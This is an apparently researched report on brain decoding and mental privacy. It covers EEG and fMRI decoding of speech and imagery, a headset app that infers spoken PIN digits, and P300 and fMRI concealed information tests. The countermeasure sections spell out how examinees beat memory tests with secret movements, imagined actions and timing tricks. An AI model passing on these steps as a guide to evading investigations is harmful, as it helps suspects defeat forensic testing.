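The decoder was scored on how often the right word was among its top ten choices from the words in a pool of 512 presentations. Across 576 versions of the decoder, this happened 6.7 percentage points more often than with shuffled data. Part of the gain could come from a word's position in the passage. In versions that used the story's context, position alone, without any EEG, accounted for 2.7 of the 7.8 points gained.

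A version that could not use context steadily improved its gain over chance from 5.0 to 10.1 points as the training data grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. Marquardt and colleagues also describe earlier work in which one person read aloud for 175 hours. The decoder in that work picked the right stretch of speech out of 512 in 48.5% of cases, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers cut the data to about three hours.

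The need for so much data currently gives an unwilling person substantial protection. Marquardt and colleagues have recorded 60 other people for one or two sessions each, but have not yet reported whether other people's data can replace the many hours from one reader.

### Digits, gender and identity from a headset

A decoder can reveal private information without producing sentences. *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, November 2026) examined what an ordinary app could learn from a headset that its user had already connected. On the major mobile platforms, an app needs permission to use the microphone and the device shows when it is recording, but neither safeguard applies to a headset's raw EEG.

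Twenty people wore an Emotiv Epoc X, a consumer headset with 14 electrodes. Each person read 100 digits aloud and listened to 1,000 recorded digits in ten voices. The researchers captured no audio, so the software had only the headset's signal.

| What the software inferred | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Digit the wearer spoke | 87.9% | 10% |
| Digit the wearer heard | 86.2% | 10% |
| Wearer's gender, while speaking | 95.0% | 50% |
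| Gender of the voice the wearer heard | 93.3% | 50% |
| Wearer's identity, while speaking | 90.9% | 5% |
| Wearer's identity, while listening | 83.4% | 5% |

These scores come from four of the electrodes, which gave better results for digits than all 14. A single electrode gave 72% on spoken digits. If few electrodes are enough, the cheapest headsets could reveal as much as more elaborate ones.

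However, the researchers tested the software only on people whose own recordings were in the training data. In the scenario they describe, a malicious app would first have to trick the user into providing labelled recordings during setup.

A more serious problem with the digit scores is that the researchers split the recordings into training and test data by individual time sample. The headset takes 128 samples per second and each spoken digit supplied 119, so samples from the same utterance could appear in both sets. If the 80/20 split was random, about 96% of test samples had an adjacent sample in the training data, recorded eight milliseconds earlier or later.

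EEG changes little in eight milliseconds, especially in its slower rhythms. The software could therefore have recognised a particular utterance from its neighbouring samples without learning what distinguishes a spoken "three" from a spoken "seven". The 87.9% does not measure how well the software would identify a digit the next time the person said it. Mandal and colleagues calculate that software this accurate would recover a four-digit PIN 60% of the time (0.8785⁴), which assumes that the accuracy holds for new utterances and that errors are independent.

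The gender and identity scores have the same weakness. The training data included the gender of each of the 16 people in that test, so once the software recognised a wearer, it could easily infer their gender too. The 95.0% gender score is therefore not evidence that a headset reveals a stranger's gender. Each person's recordings all came from a single day, so the software may have learned to identify people by how the headset sat on their heads.

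The researchers used a stricter test for detecting when someone was speaking, training a detector on the first half of each person's session and running it on the second half. It found 77% of the utterances, and about 70% of its detections were correct. This is better evidence of what a headset can reveal about new speech, although the detector still needed labelled data from the wearer.

### Muscle activity in the spoken digits

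The muscles that move the face and jaw during speech produce electrical signals far larger than the brain's. Electrodes at the front of the head pick up these muscle signals particularly well, and the four best electrodes were all there. Mandal and colleagues accept that muscle activity almost certainly contributed to the results for spoken digits.

They cite the 86.2% score for heard digits as evidence that the headset also picked up relevant brain activity, since listening involves no articulation. The score would be good evidence if it came from new digits, but the listening test split the data in the same way as the speaking test, so its score could be high for the same reason. Researchers would need to keep whole utterances out of the training data and record the facial muscles separately to settle the question. Without those checks, muscle activity could account for much of whatever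 real information the headset picked up about spoken digits.

Whether the signal comes from brain or muscle matters for mental privacy, though not for someone whose spoken PIN leaks through a headset. Software that reads muscle activity reveals what a person says, so the person can stop it by staying silent. Software that recovers heard digits from brain activity would be harder to avoid, because people do not control what others say to them.

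Earlier research on headsets also aimed at narrow targets. Mandal and colleagues cite a study, PEEP, that inferred digits as people typed them, with a success rate of 31% to 48% per digit depending on the model. Other attacks flash pictures or numbers, which the wearer has to look at, and check for a brain response called the P300.

Mandal and colleagues recommend that operating systems give apps only processed signals, such as a concentration level, and require separate permission for raw EEG. They also suggest suspending the raw signal during calls and while someone enters a password. They have not tested these defences, but these would not depend on the wearer noticing an attack.

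### Which inferences need calibration data

No EEG study described here produced accurate open text, even for people who had supplied training data. Descriptions of pictures are somewhat easier to decode because the picture limits what the text can be about, but Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), who decoded such descriptions in *From Neural Tokens to Language*, also trained their decoder on data from all six people they tested.

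EEG decoders have done better at narrow inferences. Without calibration data from a person, they can beat chance at picking from a list the picture that person is looking at, and the decoder of Zhang, Wang and colleagues did the same with heard speech for some listeners. Identifying a digit also means choosing from a short list, so it is plausible without calibration data, but BrainPhone did not test this.

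Software can identify a person from EEG only by comparing a new recording with an earlier one, but the earlier one does not need labels showing what the person was doing. Mandal and colleagues point out that EEG collected under a known account would be enough. They also cite EEG login systems that reach 97% to 98% accuracy, including for users whose data was not used to train the software. A person could therefore lose anonymity without completing a calibration task.

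Alertness sounds like an easy thing to infer, but a test of a related measure gave a poor result. Jacques, Fonya and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding*, tried to predict unseen people's reaction times from EEG. They used a collection of recordings from more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21. Their measure of error divides the typical error by the natural spread of reaction times:

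nRMSE = √((1/*N*) Σ (*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²) / SD(*y*)

Always guessing the average reaction time gives a score of 1. Their best model scored 0.98, so it explained about 4% of the variation (1 − 0.98²). This may be slightly optimistic, because they used the same data to choose between versions of the model. Reaction time is only a rough guide to alertness, so a decoder trained to detect drowsiness directly might do better.

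If someone wears a headset every day, an app that plays audio or displays words could collect labelled EEG data during ordinary use, so a decoder may soon have calibration data for that person.

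## Imagined speech and images

Most decoding experiments recover something the researchers played or showed to participants. Far fewer have tried to decode content that comes from the person's own mind, as private thoughts do, and in nearly all of these the researchers told participants what to imagine.

### Why imagined content is harder to decode

When someone imagines a picture, higher brain areas partly recreate the activity that signals from the eyes would produce in the visual cortex if the person were looking at it. Zhang and colleagues report in their November 2026 review of imagery reconstruction that this weaker signal preserves what a picture is about better than its layout.

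One fMRI experiment used four kinds of object, so chance accuracy was 25%. A decoder trained and tested on viewing was right 67% of the time, and one trained and tested on imagining was right 50% of the time. Training on one and testing on the other gave 47% and 52%, depending on the direction. A decoder trained on viewing therefore identified imagined objects about as well as one trained on imagining.

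Imagined pictures are also harder to decode because researchers don't know exactly when the imagining begins. Researchers know when a picture appears on a screen, so they can line up the recordings and average them. People start imagining at a slightly different moment after each cue, which blurs the average, and an unprompted thought has no cue. This matters most for EEG and MEG, which track rapid changes. Some EEG experiments have sorted imagined pictures into categories, but one did no better than chance at any moment. Zhang and colleagues found no EEG or MEG study that had reconstructed an imagined picture and scored the result against a target picture.

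Researchers also have no record of what a person imagined. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025), a thesis, describes two ways to study inner speech. Researchers can tell people beforehand what to say silently at each cue, or let them choose and ask them afterwards what they said. The first method mostly tests repetition, and the second depends on the person's memory and honesty.

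### Scenes imagined on cue

In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues scanned six people over ten or eleven sessions each. Every participant saw more than 8,000 photographs and written captions, and the researchers trained a separate decoder on each person's responses. Before the first scan, each person picked three scene descriptions from a list of 20 and memorised a number for each. When a number appeared in the scanner, they imagined the matching scene for ten seconds. They did this about 26 times per scene, for a total of over four minutes each.

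The decoder had trained only on seen pictures and captions. The researchers scored it by pairwise accuracy, the share of wrong candidates that it ranks below the right one, for which chance is 50%. It scored 84% when the candidates were the person's three imagined scenes and 72% when the researchers added 70 others. With *n* candidates, pairwise accuracy *a* corresponds to an average rank of

1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)

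With 73 candidates and an accuracy of 72.47%, the right scene would rank about 21st on average (1 + 72 × 0.2753), compared with 37th by guessing. The decoder could narrow down what someone was imagining, but it was far from picking out the scene.

Both accuracy scores were also much lower when the decoder's output was not rescaled using all three imagined scenes together. Someone trying to decode a single thought would have nothing comparable to use for rescaling. Nikolaus and colleagues did not test whether one person's decoder worked on another person's imagination.

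Zhang and colleagues compiled results for four other people, from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They learned a letter for each of 12 pictures, then imagined the picture when they saw its letter. The decoders had trained on about 40 hours of scans of each person looking at photographs. Human raters compared each reconstruction with one that the same decoder had made from different brain activity, so chance was again 50%.

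| Decoder | Simple shapes, seen | Simple shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |

MindEye2 was the best decoder for scenes people were looking at but the worst for scenes they imagined, so a decoder's accuracy on seen scenes is a poor guide to its accuracy on imagined ones.

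The scores of over 80% look impressive, but they average several attempts at imagining each picture, and a two-way choice can be easy. Suppose that a test has *k* equally common categories, and that a decoder always recovers the category but nothing else about the picture. It guesses when the wrong option is from the same category and is right otherwise, so its accuracy is

(1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*)

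With ten categories, that is 95%. A high score can therefore come from knowing only that someone imagined an animal.

The participants had also seen the pictures before. Zhang and colleagues found no study that had scored a reconstruction of a newly invented image against a target picture, and no imagery result that isolated the benefit of functional alignment between people. The closest evidence of transfer comes from the aphasia research, in which transferred decoders produced descriptions of concepts that patients were imagining.

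### Silent descriptions of pictures

In *MindAlign*, Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) tried to decode sentences that people composed silently. Over seven days of fMRI scanning, five Japanese speakers each looked at 560 photographs. They silently described each one in four eight-second periods, first the whole picture and then objects marked with a box. Participants used their own words to describe what the researchers assigned.

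A network trained separately for each person turned the fMRI recording into an embedding. A second step used this embedding to prompt LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. The table gives BERTScores, and all but the two reference values are averages over the five people.

| What the researchers compared with the written description | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| An unrelated description | 0.660 |
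| Text from noise and the photograph | 0.724 |
| Text from brain data alone | 0.736 |
| Text from brain data and the photograph | 0.755 |
| The person's own spoken description | 0.777 |

When the decoder also had the photograph, it produced better text from real brain data than from noise for all five people. But the noise test exaggerates how much the brain data added. The researchers trained the decoder on real recordings and switched to noise only for the test, which disrupted its output. For a photograph of a bird, it produced sentences about a sofa, a television and a laptop. A fairer test would compare the decoder with the same system trained on photographs alone.

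The high score for such irrelevant sentences also suggests that typical phrasing raised BERTScores a lot. For two of the five people, text from brain data alone scored slightly lower than text from noise and the photograph.

A more basic problem is that participants were looking at the photograph while they described it. The first network learned partly from embeddings of the photographs, and ten of the 23 brain regions the researchers selected mainly process vision. When the decoder produced the word "bird", it may have recovered what the person saw rather than what they silently said. Having people describe a remembered photograph while looking at a blank screen would help separate the two.

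Liu and colleagues also combined one person's first network with a second step trained on someone else. The average score with brain data alone fell from 0.736 to about 0.708. The second step, which turns embeddings into sentences, therefore transferred between people to some extent, but the first network, which interprets brain activity, still required seven days of scans from the person being decoded.

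### Inner speech from implanted electrodes

The strongest evidence that inner speech can be decoded comes from people with surgically implanted brain electrodes. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. For three of them, the researchers trained decoders on up to an hour of sentences the person imagined saying on cue and on earlier recordings of the person trying to speak aloud.

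With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates for the three participants were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26% to 54%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance in all three participants. Someone who agrees to have their attempted speech decoded may therefore supply data that can also be used to decode their inner speech.

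Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One participant memorised three arrows and reproduced their directions with a joystick. While she held the sequence in mind, software could identify each arrow's direction better than chance. It could not when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised the same kind of movements as a line drawing. She was probably silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". The signal grew stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows in words. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while making the movements.

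In another task, two people counted shapes on a screen. Kunz and colleagues restricted the decoder to number words and made it choose each number independently, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers still rose during each trial. But when participants thought freely about something, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish these sentences because they could not tell whether the output represented the participants' thoughts.

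These experiments show that a decoder can detect inner speech that participants were not asked to produce, at least when the task is simple and the researchers know what to look for. The experiments required surgery and calibration data from each participant, so they do not show that anyone could do the same from outside the skull.

### An imagined password

A person who communicates through an implant does not want it to output everything they say silently to themselves. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the one for decoders of attempted speech, they added inner speech to the training data and labelled it as silence. In tests on existing recordings, the decoder then largely ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech about as well. They have not yet tested this during live use.

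One study used a password to keep an inner-speech decoder locked until the person imagined saying a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly recognised whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval: 93.2% to nearly 100%), which matches 79 correct results out of 80.

Both safeguards protect against accidents, but neither would stop someone who controls the software. The electrodes keep recording while the system is locked, so that person could remove the password check or run a different decoder on the stored recordings.

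Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026), in *BrainWhisperer*, suggest passwords as future work for their decoder of implant recordings. They also state that decoding needs the user's cooperation and that silent counting or an inner monologue can disrupt it, but they report no test of this. The results of Kunz and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since their decoder picked up silent counting. A person might hide one thought by producing another that the implant can also detect.

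BrainWhisperer's results suggest that implant decoders can benefit from other people's data. In one test, adding recordings from other experiments lowered BrainWhisperer's word error rate from 9.8% to 8.9%. But the decoder has a component fitted to each recording session, so it still needs calibration data from the user.

### Checking a decoded thought

Researchers can score an imagined picture only against the one they asked for. Zhang and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as an inequality. Let *Î* be the reconstruction, *c* the requested picture and *s* what the person really imagined, and let *d* measure the distance between two pictures. Then

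|*d*(*Î*, *c*) − *d*(*Î*, *s*)| ≤ *d*(*c*, *s*)

The left side is the error in the score, which can be as large as the difference between the requested picture and the imagined one. If a willing volunteer has memorised the picture, that difference may be small. If someone was told to picture a room but deliberately thought of a beach, it may be so large that the score is little evidence of whether the decoder worked. A poor match could mean that the decoder failed or that it correctly recovered the beach.

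Asking the person only partly solves this. MindAlign's participants wrote down their silent descriptions more than a month after the scans, in one sentence per photograph, which the researchers used as the target for all four descriptions. The sentences closely matched spoken descriptions of the same photographs. This shows that people describe a photograph consistently, but not that the participants remembered their exact thoughts. Someone under investigation would also have a reason to lie, so an investigator would have reason to doubt even an honest denial.

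Even an honest person might not recognise what was decoded from their brain. People with aphantasia cannot form mental images voluntarily, yet one fMRI study in the review decoded what they were trying to imagine from their early visual cortex. The activity patterns did not match those from seeing the same things, so a decoder trained on brain activity during viewing might fail on these people.

Researchers can at least check whether an output depends on the recording. Zhang and colleagues propose running the same decoder on brain activity from a different trial and measuring how much the score drops:

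Λ = (score with the right recording) − (score with a mismatched recording)

If a decoder scores 80% with the right recording and 65% with a mismatched one, and chance is 50%, only half of its 30-point advantage over chance comes from the right recording. If the mismatched recording is from the same category, the comparison also tests whether the decoder recovered more than the category. Zhang and colleagues examined ten studies and found that one fully reported a control of this general kind and five partially reported one. A good result would show that the brain data mattered, but not that every detail in the decoded picture or sentence was right.

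### Present protection and later use

Decoding is less accurate for imagined content than for perceived content, and *Dynadiff* and other papers on image decoding treat this drop as a form of protection. That is currently reasonable for recordings made from outside the skull, where the best results needed many hours of the person's own data, repeated attempts to imagine the same thing and a short list of possible answers. An unwilling person can refuse to imagine the requested picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends.

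But this protection depends partly on the software. In the comparison of imagined scenes, the decoders used viewing data from the same four people, yet their scores ranged from 65% to 83%. A better decoder could reveal more of what someone imagines without new calibration data. It would still need a recording of the person imagining something, but the person may have agreed only to a viewing experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that consent forms state whether researchers may apply the resulting models to imagined content. That condition would come too late for datasets that are already public, unless it also bound the people who had downloaded them.

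## Brain-based memory and lie tests on people who resist

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far was trying to help, apart from the few volunteers who resisted the Texas language decoder. Tests for hidden memories, by contrast, are meant for people with strong reasons to spoil the result. For more than 20 years, researchers have studied how to beat the EEG versions. These tests recover far less than a decoder does, only a yes-or-no answer about whether a person recognises a detail the examiner already knows.

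### The concealed information test

Suppose someone stole a ring from a desk drawer and the police kept secret what was taken. In a concealed information test, a suspect watches words such as "watch", "bracelet" and "ring" appear one at a time, repeatedly and in random order. An innocent person has no reason to respond differently to "ring". The thief recognises it, which produces a larger P300, a peak in the EEG between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the word appears. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) explains that the P300 follows events that are both infrequent and meaningful to the person.

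Researchers call the crime detail the probe and the comparable items irrelevants. They also pick one irrelevant item as a target. The suspect must press a "yes" button for the target and "no" for everything else, so researchers can tell from missed targets that the suspect is not paying attention. A guilty suspect lies by pressing "no" for the probe, but the test detects recognition rather than the lie, so it can also flag a witness or someone who heard about the ring from a friend.

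The test needs no calibration data because it compares a person's responses with one another. A single P300 is hard to pick out from the rest of the EEG, so the software averages many responses. The usual procedure is:

1. Draw recordings at random from the person's responses to the probe, allowing repeats, and measure the P300 in their average.
2. Do the same with the responses to irrelevant items.
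3. Subtract the second P300 from the first to get a difference, *D*.
4. Repeat this at least 100 times.

The software decides that the person recognises the probe if

mean(*D*) > 1.29 × SD(*D*),

where SD is the standard deviation. This sets the confidence level at 90%, so about one innocent person in ten could fail on a single detail by luck.

Testing several details separately lowers that risk. The psychologist David Lykken, who invented the test for use with skin responses, asked six questions with six possible answers each. If an innocent person's strongest response falls on each answer equally often, the probability that it falls on the crime detail in at least four questions is

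Σ<sub>*k*=4…6</sub> C(6, *k*) (1/6)<sup>*k*</sup> (5/6)<sup>6−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

Keeping earlier brain recordings private does not help a suspect, because the test does not use them. A suspect can resist only by refusing the test or interfering with it.

### Giving irrelevant items a meaning

*Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) reports an easy way to interfere with these tests. Of 33 students, 22 carried out a mock crime, such as taking a ring from a drawer, and 11 did not. The researchers taught half of the guilty students a countermeasure. When an irrelevant item appeared, these students secretly pressed a finger slightly harder against one leg, wiggled a big toe inside a shoe, or imagined the experimenter slapping them in the face, depending on the item's category.

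The test caught nine of the 11 guilty students who did not resist, but only two of the 11 who used the countermeasure. A difference that large would arise by chance about 0.9% of the time. The paper gives 8%, which does not match its counts. The test also wrongly flagged one of the 11 innocent students.

The countermeasure makes irrelevant items meaningful by turning them into cues for an action. They then evoke a P300 too, so the response to the probe no longer stands out and *D* falls towards zero, as it would for an innocent person.

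Distraction alone works much less well. It was largely ineffective in a pilot study by Rosenfeld and colleagues and in another experiment they cite, in which people counted backwards by sevens. Counting probably draws attention away from all the items about equally, so the probe still stands out. A countermeasure's success against one kind of brain test is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

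The results also depend on how the examiner analyses the recordings. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried an older analysis, which checks whether the response to the probe is shaped more like the response to a target or to an irrelevant item. It detected six of the 11 guilty students who used the countermeasure and six of the 11 who did not, so it missed nearly half of the guilty students even when they did not resist.

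### Can examiners spot the countermeasure?

An examiner is unlikely to see a countermeasure such as moving a toe inside a shoe. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 overview, describes purely mental countermeasures as potentially the most harmful because they leave nothing to see.

Slow reaction times can reveal that someone is using the countermeasure, because remembering which secret act goes with which item takes time. But in the mock-crime experiment, at least five of the students who used it responded as quickly as guilty students who didn't, and beat the test, while the only two who were caught were the slowest.

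Rosenfeld and colleagues tested advanced students three times, a week apart, on whether they recognised their own birth dates. In the second week, when the students used the countermeasure, they reacted to irrelevant items so slowly that their reaction times did not overlap with those from the first week. However, a follow-up showed that people could easily hide the difference between items by slowing all their responses.

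In the third week, the students stopped using the countermeasure and their reaction times returned to normal, yet the test still missed five of 12. Repeated testing alone does not explain this, because the test caught nine of ten people in their third week who had never learned the countermeasure. The researchers did not establish why the effect lasted. If the effect is common, a suspect could practise the countermeasure beforehand and then take the test without doing anything the examiner could detect.

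### What people can do without instruction

The researchers had told the students what to do, but people who have to guess may do the wrong thing. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites an early skin-response experiment in which people became easier to detect when they aimed their countermeasures at the crime details. Countermeasures work when they strengthen responses to the other items, which is not obvious to someone trying to hide a reaction.

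Many people would attempt countermeasures. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a study of a different polygraph test in which about 68% of guilty participants and 46% of innocent ones reported attempting them. The US National Research Council warned against assuming that innocent people attempt them as often when the stakes are real.

Beating these tests does not seem to require unusual ability. The students in the mock-crime experiment took part to fulfil a course requirement, and the researchers considered them unmotivated and unsophisticated, but nine of the 11 beat the test after one set of instructions. These experiments show that beginners can succeed when instructed, but not how many people would discover the method themselves.

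People can also spoil a test openly. The researchers excluded four participants from the mock-crime experiment for blinking too much and two for not following instructions. A suspect who did the same would prevent a result, but the examiner would know why. The published accuracy figures exclude such people.

### A test built to withstand countermeasures

In the older test, a person has to decide whether each item is a target, which diverts attention from recognising the probe. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008) separated the two tasks in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*. A probe or irrelevant word appears in white, and the person presses the same "I saw it" button whatever the word is. Between one and two seconds later, the word appears in colour, and the person presses one button for green and another for any other colour. Every 20 to 30 trials, the examiner asks what the last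 white word was, so that people cannot let their eyes blur to avoid reading.

Twelve students took this test in three successive weeks while trying to hide that they recognized a family name, their mother's first name or their home town. The researchers told them in advance how the countermeasure worked and which irrelevant words they would see. The table compares the number caught with the results of the earlier birth-date experiment. In the stricter analysis, the P300 for the probe had to exceed the largest P300 for any irrelevant word, rather than the average for all the irrelevant words.

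| Week | Countermeasure | Older test | New test | New test, stricter analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet taught | 12 of 13 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 2 | In use | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 3 | Taught but not in use | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

In a second experiment, 12 people recruited from the Chicago area learned the countermeasure just before using it. The test caught at least 11 of them in both the first and second weeks. It flagged one or none of 12 innocent people, depending on the analysis.

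The countermeasure made irrelevant words more meaningful, as before, but this time it also increased the P300 for the probe, the sign of recognition that people were trying to hide. According to the researchers, people had to check each white word to decide whether to perform an act, so they paid more attention to the probe as well.

All 12 students also reacted more slowly in the second week than in the first, which revealed their use of the countermeasure. But a real suspect would be unlikely to provide an honest session for comparison. Examiners can instead check whether someone is slower on irrelevant words than on the probe, since people who do not resist tend to be slower on the probe.

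Researchers later found a way around the reaction-time check. Murphy and Rissman describe a method called lumping, in which people perform the secret act and press the "I saw it" button at the same time. This can remove the delay, although tests using the P300 still identified more than 80% of guilty people who had trained to do it. They also cite two papers, from 2013 and 2015, in which people weakened their P300 by suppressing memories of an event. This may be impossible with something as familiar as one's own name.

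The 2008 results may be too favourable for the same reason. Family names and home towns are far more familiar than the colour of the paper lining a drawer, and Murphy and Rissman report that P300 tests are less sensitive to details people picked up incidentally. In another experiment they describe, people wore a camera for four hours of ordinary life. The next day, a P300 test correctly separated all 12 people shown words about their own activities from 12 shown only unrelated words. None of the participants appears to have used countermeasures.

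### Other ways to block resistance

Proponents of a version called brain fingerprinting try to force people to cooperate. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* reports that people facing real consequences covertly do everything they can to avoid cooperating, so it requires them to choose between buttons on every trial. They have to read each item to choose, which should stop them from ignoring the screen. However, the 2004 experiment also required this choice, and the students who beat the test pressed the right button more than 90% of the time.

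Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, proposed showing items so fast that people barely perceive the ones they don't already know. This leaves a person little chance to recognise an irrelevant item and perform a secret act.

*The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, from 2022, describes a version of the concealed information test that records responses to feedback during the test as well as the P300 for recognition. Earlier studies had found this version very accurate but had not established whether it would stay accurate when people used countermeasures.

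The 2012 overview gives some evidence from tests of bodily responses that measuring a second signal can help. In two studies, mental countermeasures made skin responses less useful but did not affect a measure of breathing. Someone who knew about both measures might still find a countermeasure that affected both.

### Hiding a memory from fMRI

Similar methods can defeat fMRI tests. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Ganis and colleagues reported that detection accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when people made tiny secret movements in response to irrelevant items. A later fMRI study, described in Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques*, tested purely mental countermeasures, which leave no movement to detect.

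These tests look for a stronger response to a known detail. Classifiers can instead use the whole pattern of brain activity, which might be harder to disguise. In *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015) tested this with 24 young men. They memorised 200 faces and returned to the scanner the next day to see them mixed with 200 new ones. For the first half of the session, the men answered honestly whether they recognised each face. The researchers used these responses to train a separate classifier for each person.

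The researchers then asked participants to fool the computer. For familiar faces, participants were to press "new" and concentrate on features of the photograph they had not noticed before, such as the lighting or the edges of lines. For new faces, they were to press "old", think of someone they knew who looked similar, and relive memories of that person. The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen familiar face as more likely to be familiar than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.67 on honest trials and 0.51 during concealment, which was no better than chance. On the 10% of trials where the classifiers were most confident, accuracy fell from 73% to 52%.

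Concealment took a few seconds to work, because participants had to recognise a face before they knew which strategy to use. Four to six seconds after a face appeared, the AUC was still 0.55, and it tended to be higher in people with better memories. When the researchers trained classifiers on this early stage of honest trials and tested them on a later stage of concealment, the AUC was 0.43. A score below 0.5 means that the classifiers tended to label familiar faces as new and new faces as familiar.

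An examiner with data from people concealing their memories could do better. Uncapher and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the concealment trials and tested them on others, and these classifiers performed better than those trained and tested on honest trials. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of adaptation with the Texas language decoder.

However, the new classifiers may have learned to detect the strategies rather than the memories. Studying the lighting in a photograph is very different from reliving a memory of a friend, and in this experiment, which of the two a person was doing indicated whether the face was familiar. Someone who did the same thing for every face would not reveal this. In an earlier experiment that Uncapher and colleagues cite, people rated how attractive each face was instead of trying to remember it, and detection fell almost to chance.

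The examiner would also need labelled examples of the suspect's concealment, and even the original classifiers needed about 200 honest answers from each person. Unlike the P300 test, this method therefore needs the suspect to cooperate in training, which they could refuse to do.

### Machine learning on people it has not seen

Training software on other people would remove that requirement. Kim, Cheon and colleagues did this for the P300 test in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity* (2025), with funding from South Korea's Supreme Prosecutors' Office. Two earlier studies applied deep learning to EEG versions of the test, but one used the same people for training and testing, and the other fitted its software to each person.

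Kim and colleagues set a harder task than most mock-crime studies do. All participants reached into five boxes and identified jewellery and watches by touch, so the irrelevant items were also familiar. Half of them also stole an item from one of the boxes. The researchers told everyone that a guilty verdict would cut their payment by 40%, but later paid everyone in full. During the test, participants read sentences asking whether they had stolen each item.

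The analysis covered 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The usual comparison of P300s identified only 15 of the guilty people, probably because the irrelevant items also meant something to them. A neural network called EEGNet identified 23. Each method wrongly flagged one innocent person.

EEGNet had not trained on data from the people it was tested on, so its result is strictly zero-shot. It still compared each person's responses to the probe, the target and the irrelevant items, but it had learned from other people's data which differences to look for. It used a full second of EEG from 30 electrodes, while the standard method used only the P300 at one electrode.

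The study's false-positive rate is less certain than its result suggests. The researchers expanded the training data by mixing recordings from different participants. Without this step, the network caught the same number of guilty people but wrongly flagged four innocent people instead of one. The researchers also tried six kinds of machine-learning model on the same 60 people and highlighted the best, which tends to make that model look better than it would on new people.

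None of the participants used a countermeasure. A secret toe movement might not work against a network that uses more than the P300, or it might produce patterns unlike anything in the training data and cause unpredictable errors. Researchers could train a network on people using known countermeasures, but they would need to test it on people using different ones.

### How many positive results would be false

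Even a test that rarely flags innocent people can produce mostly false accusations if few people tested are guilty. For example, investigators might test 1,000 employees, ten of whom took part in a theft. Their test might have the same detection and error rates as EEGNet's best result, which detected 23 of 30 guilty people (77%) and wrongly flagged one of 30 innocent people (3.3%).

| | Number tested | Flagged | Cleared |
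|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 10 | About 8 | About 2 |
| Innocent | 990 | 33 | 957 |

The test flags about 41 people, of whom 33 are innocent. Roughly four out of five positive results are false. In general, if *g* is the share of guilty people, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that someone with a positive result is guilty is

P(guilty | positive) = *sg* / (*sg* + *f*(1 − *g*)).

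Here, a positive result would be right about 19% of the time, or 0.0077/(0.0077 + 0.033). For it to be right 95% of the time, about 45% of the people tested would have to be guilty. Investigators would therefore need strong evidence against someone before a positive result could make them 95% sure of that person's guilt.

The 3.3% is also uncertain, because one error among 30 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 17%. At that rate, the test would flag around 170 innocent employees.

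Countermeasures would make the positive results even less reliable. If all ten guilty employees used one and the detection rate fell to 18%, as it did in the 2004 mock-crime experiment, the test would catch about two of them. It would still flag 33 innocent people, so about 95% of positive results would be false.

The calculation also assumes that innocent employees do not know what was stolen. Murphy and Rissman describe mock-crime research in which innocent people who knew the crime details were almost impossible to distinguish from guilty ones. If one in 20 innocent employees had heard about the stolen item and the test flagged them as often as it flags guilty people, false positives would rise from 33 to about 69.

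## Chile's constitutional protection and the Emotiv ruling

The law may still protect a person who cannot resist a brain test. In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and in August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets. The ruling depended on what a customer had agreed to and how the company stored his recordings, not on decoded thoughts. Chilean law is much less clear about recordings made for one purpose and decoded years later for another.

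### The 2021 amendment

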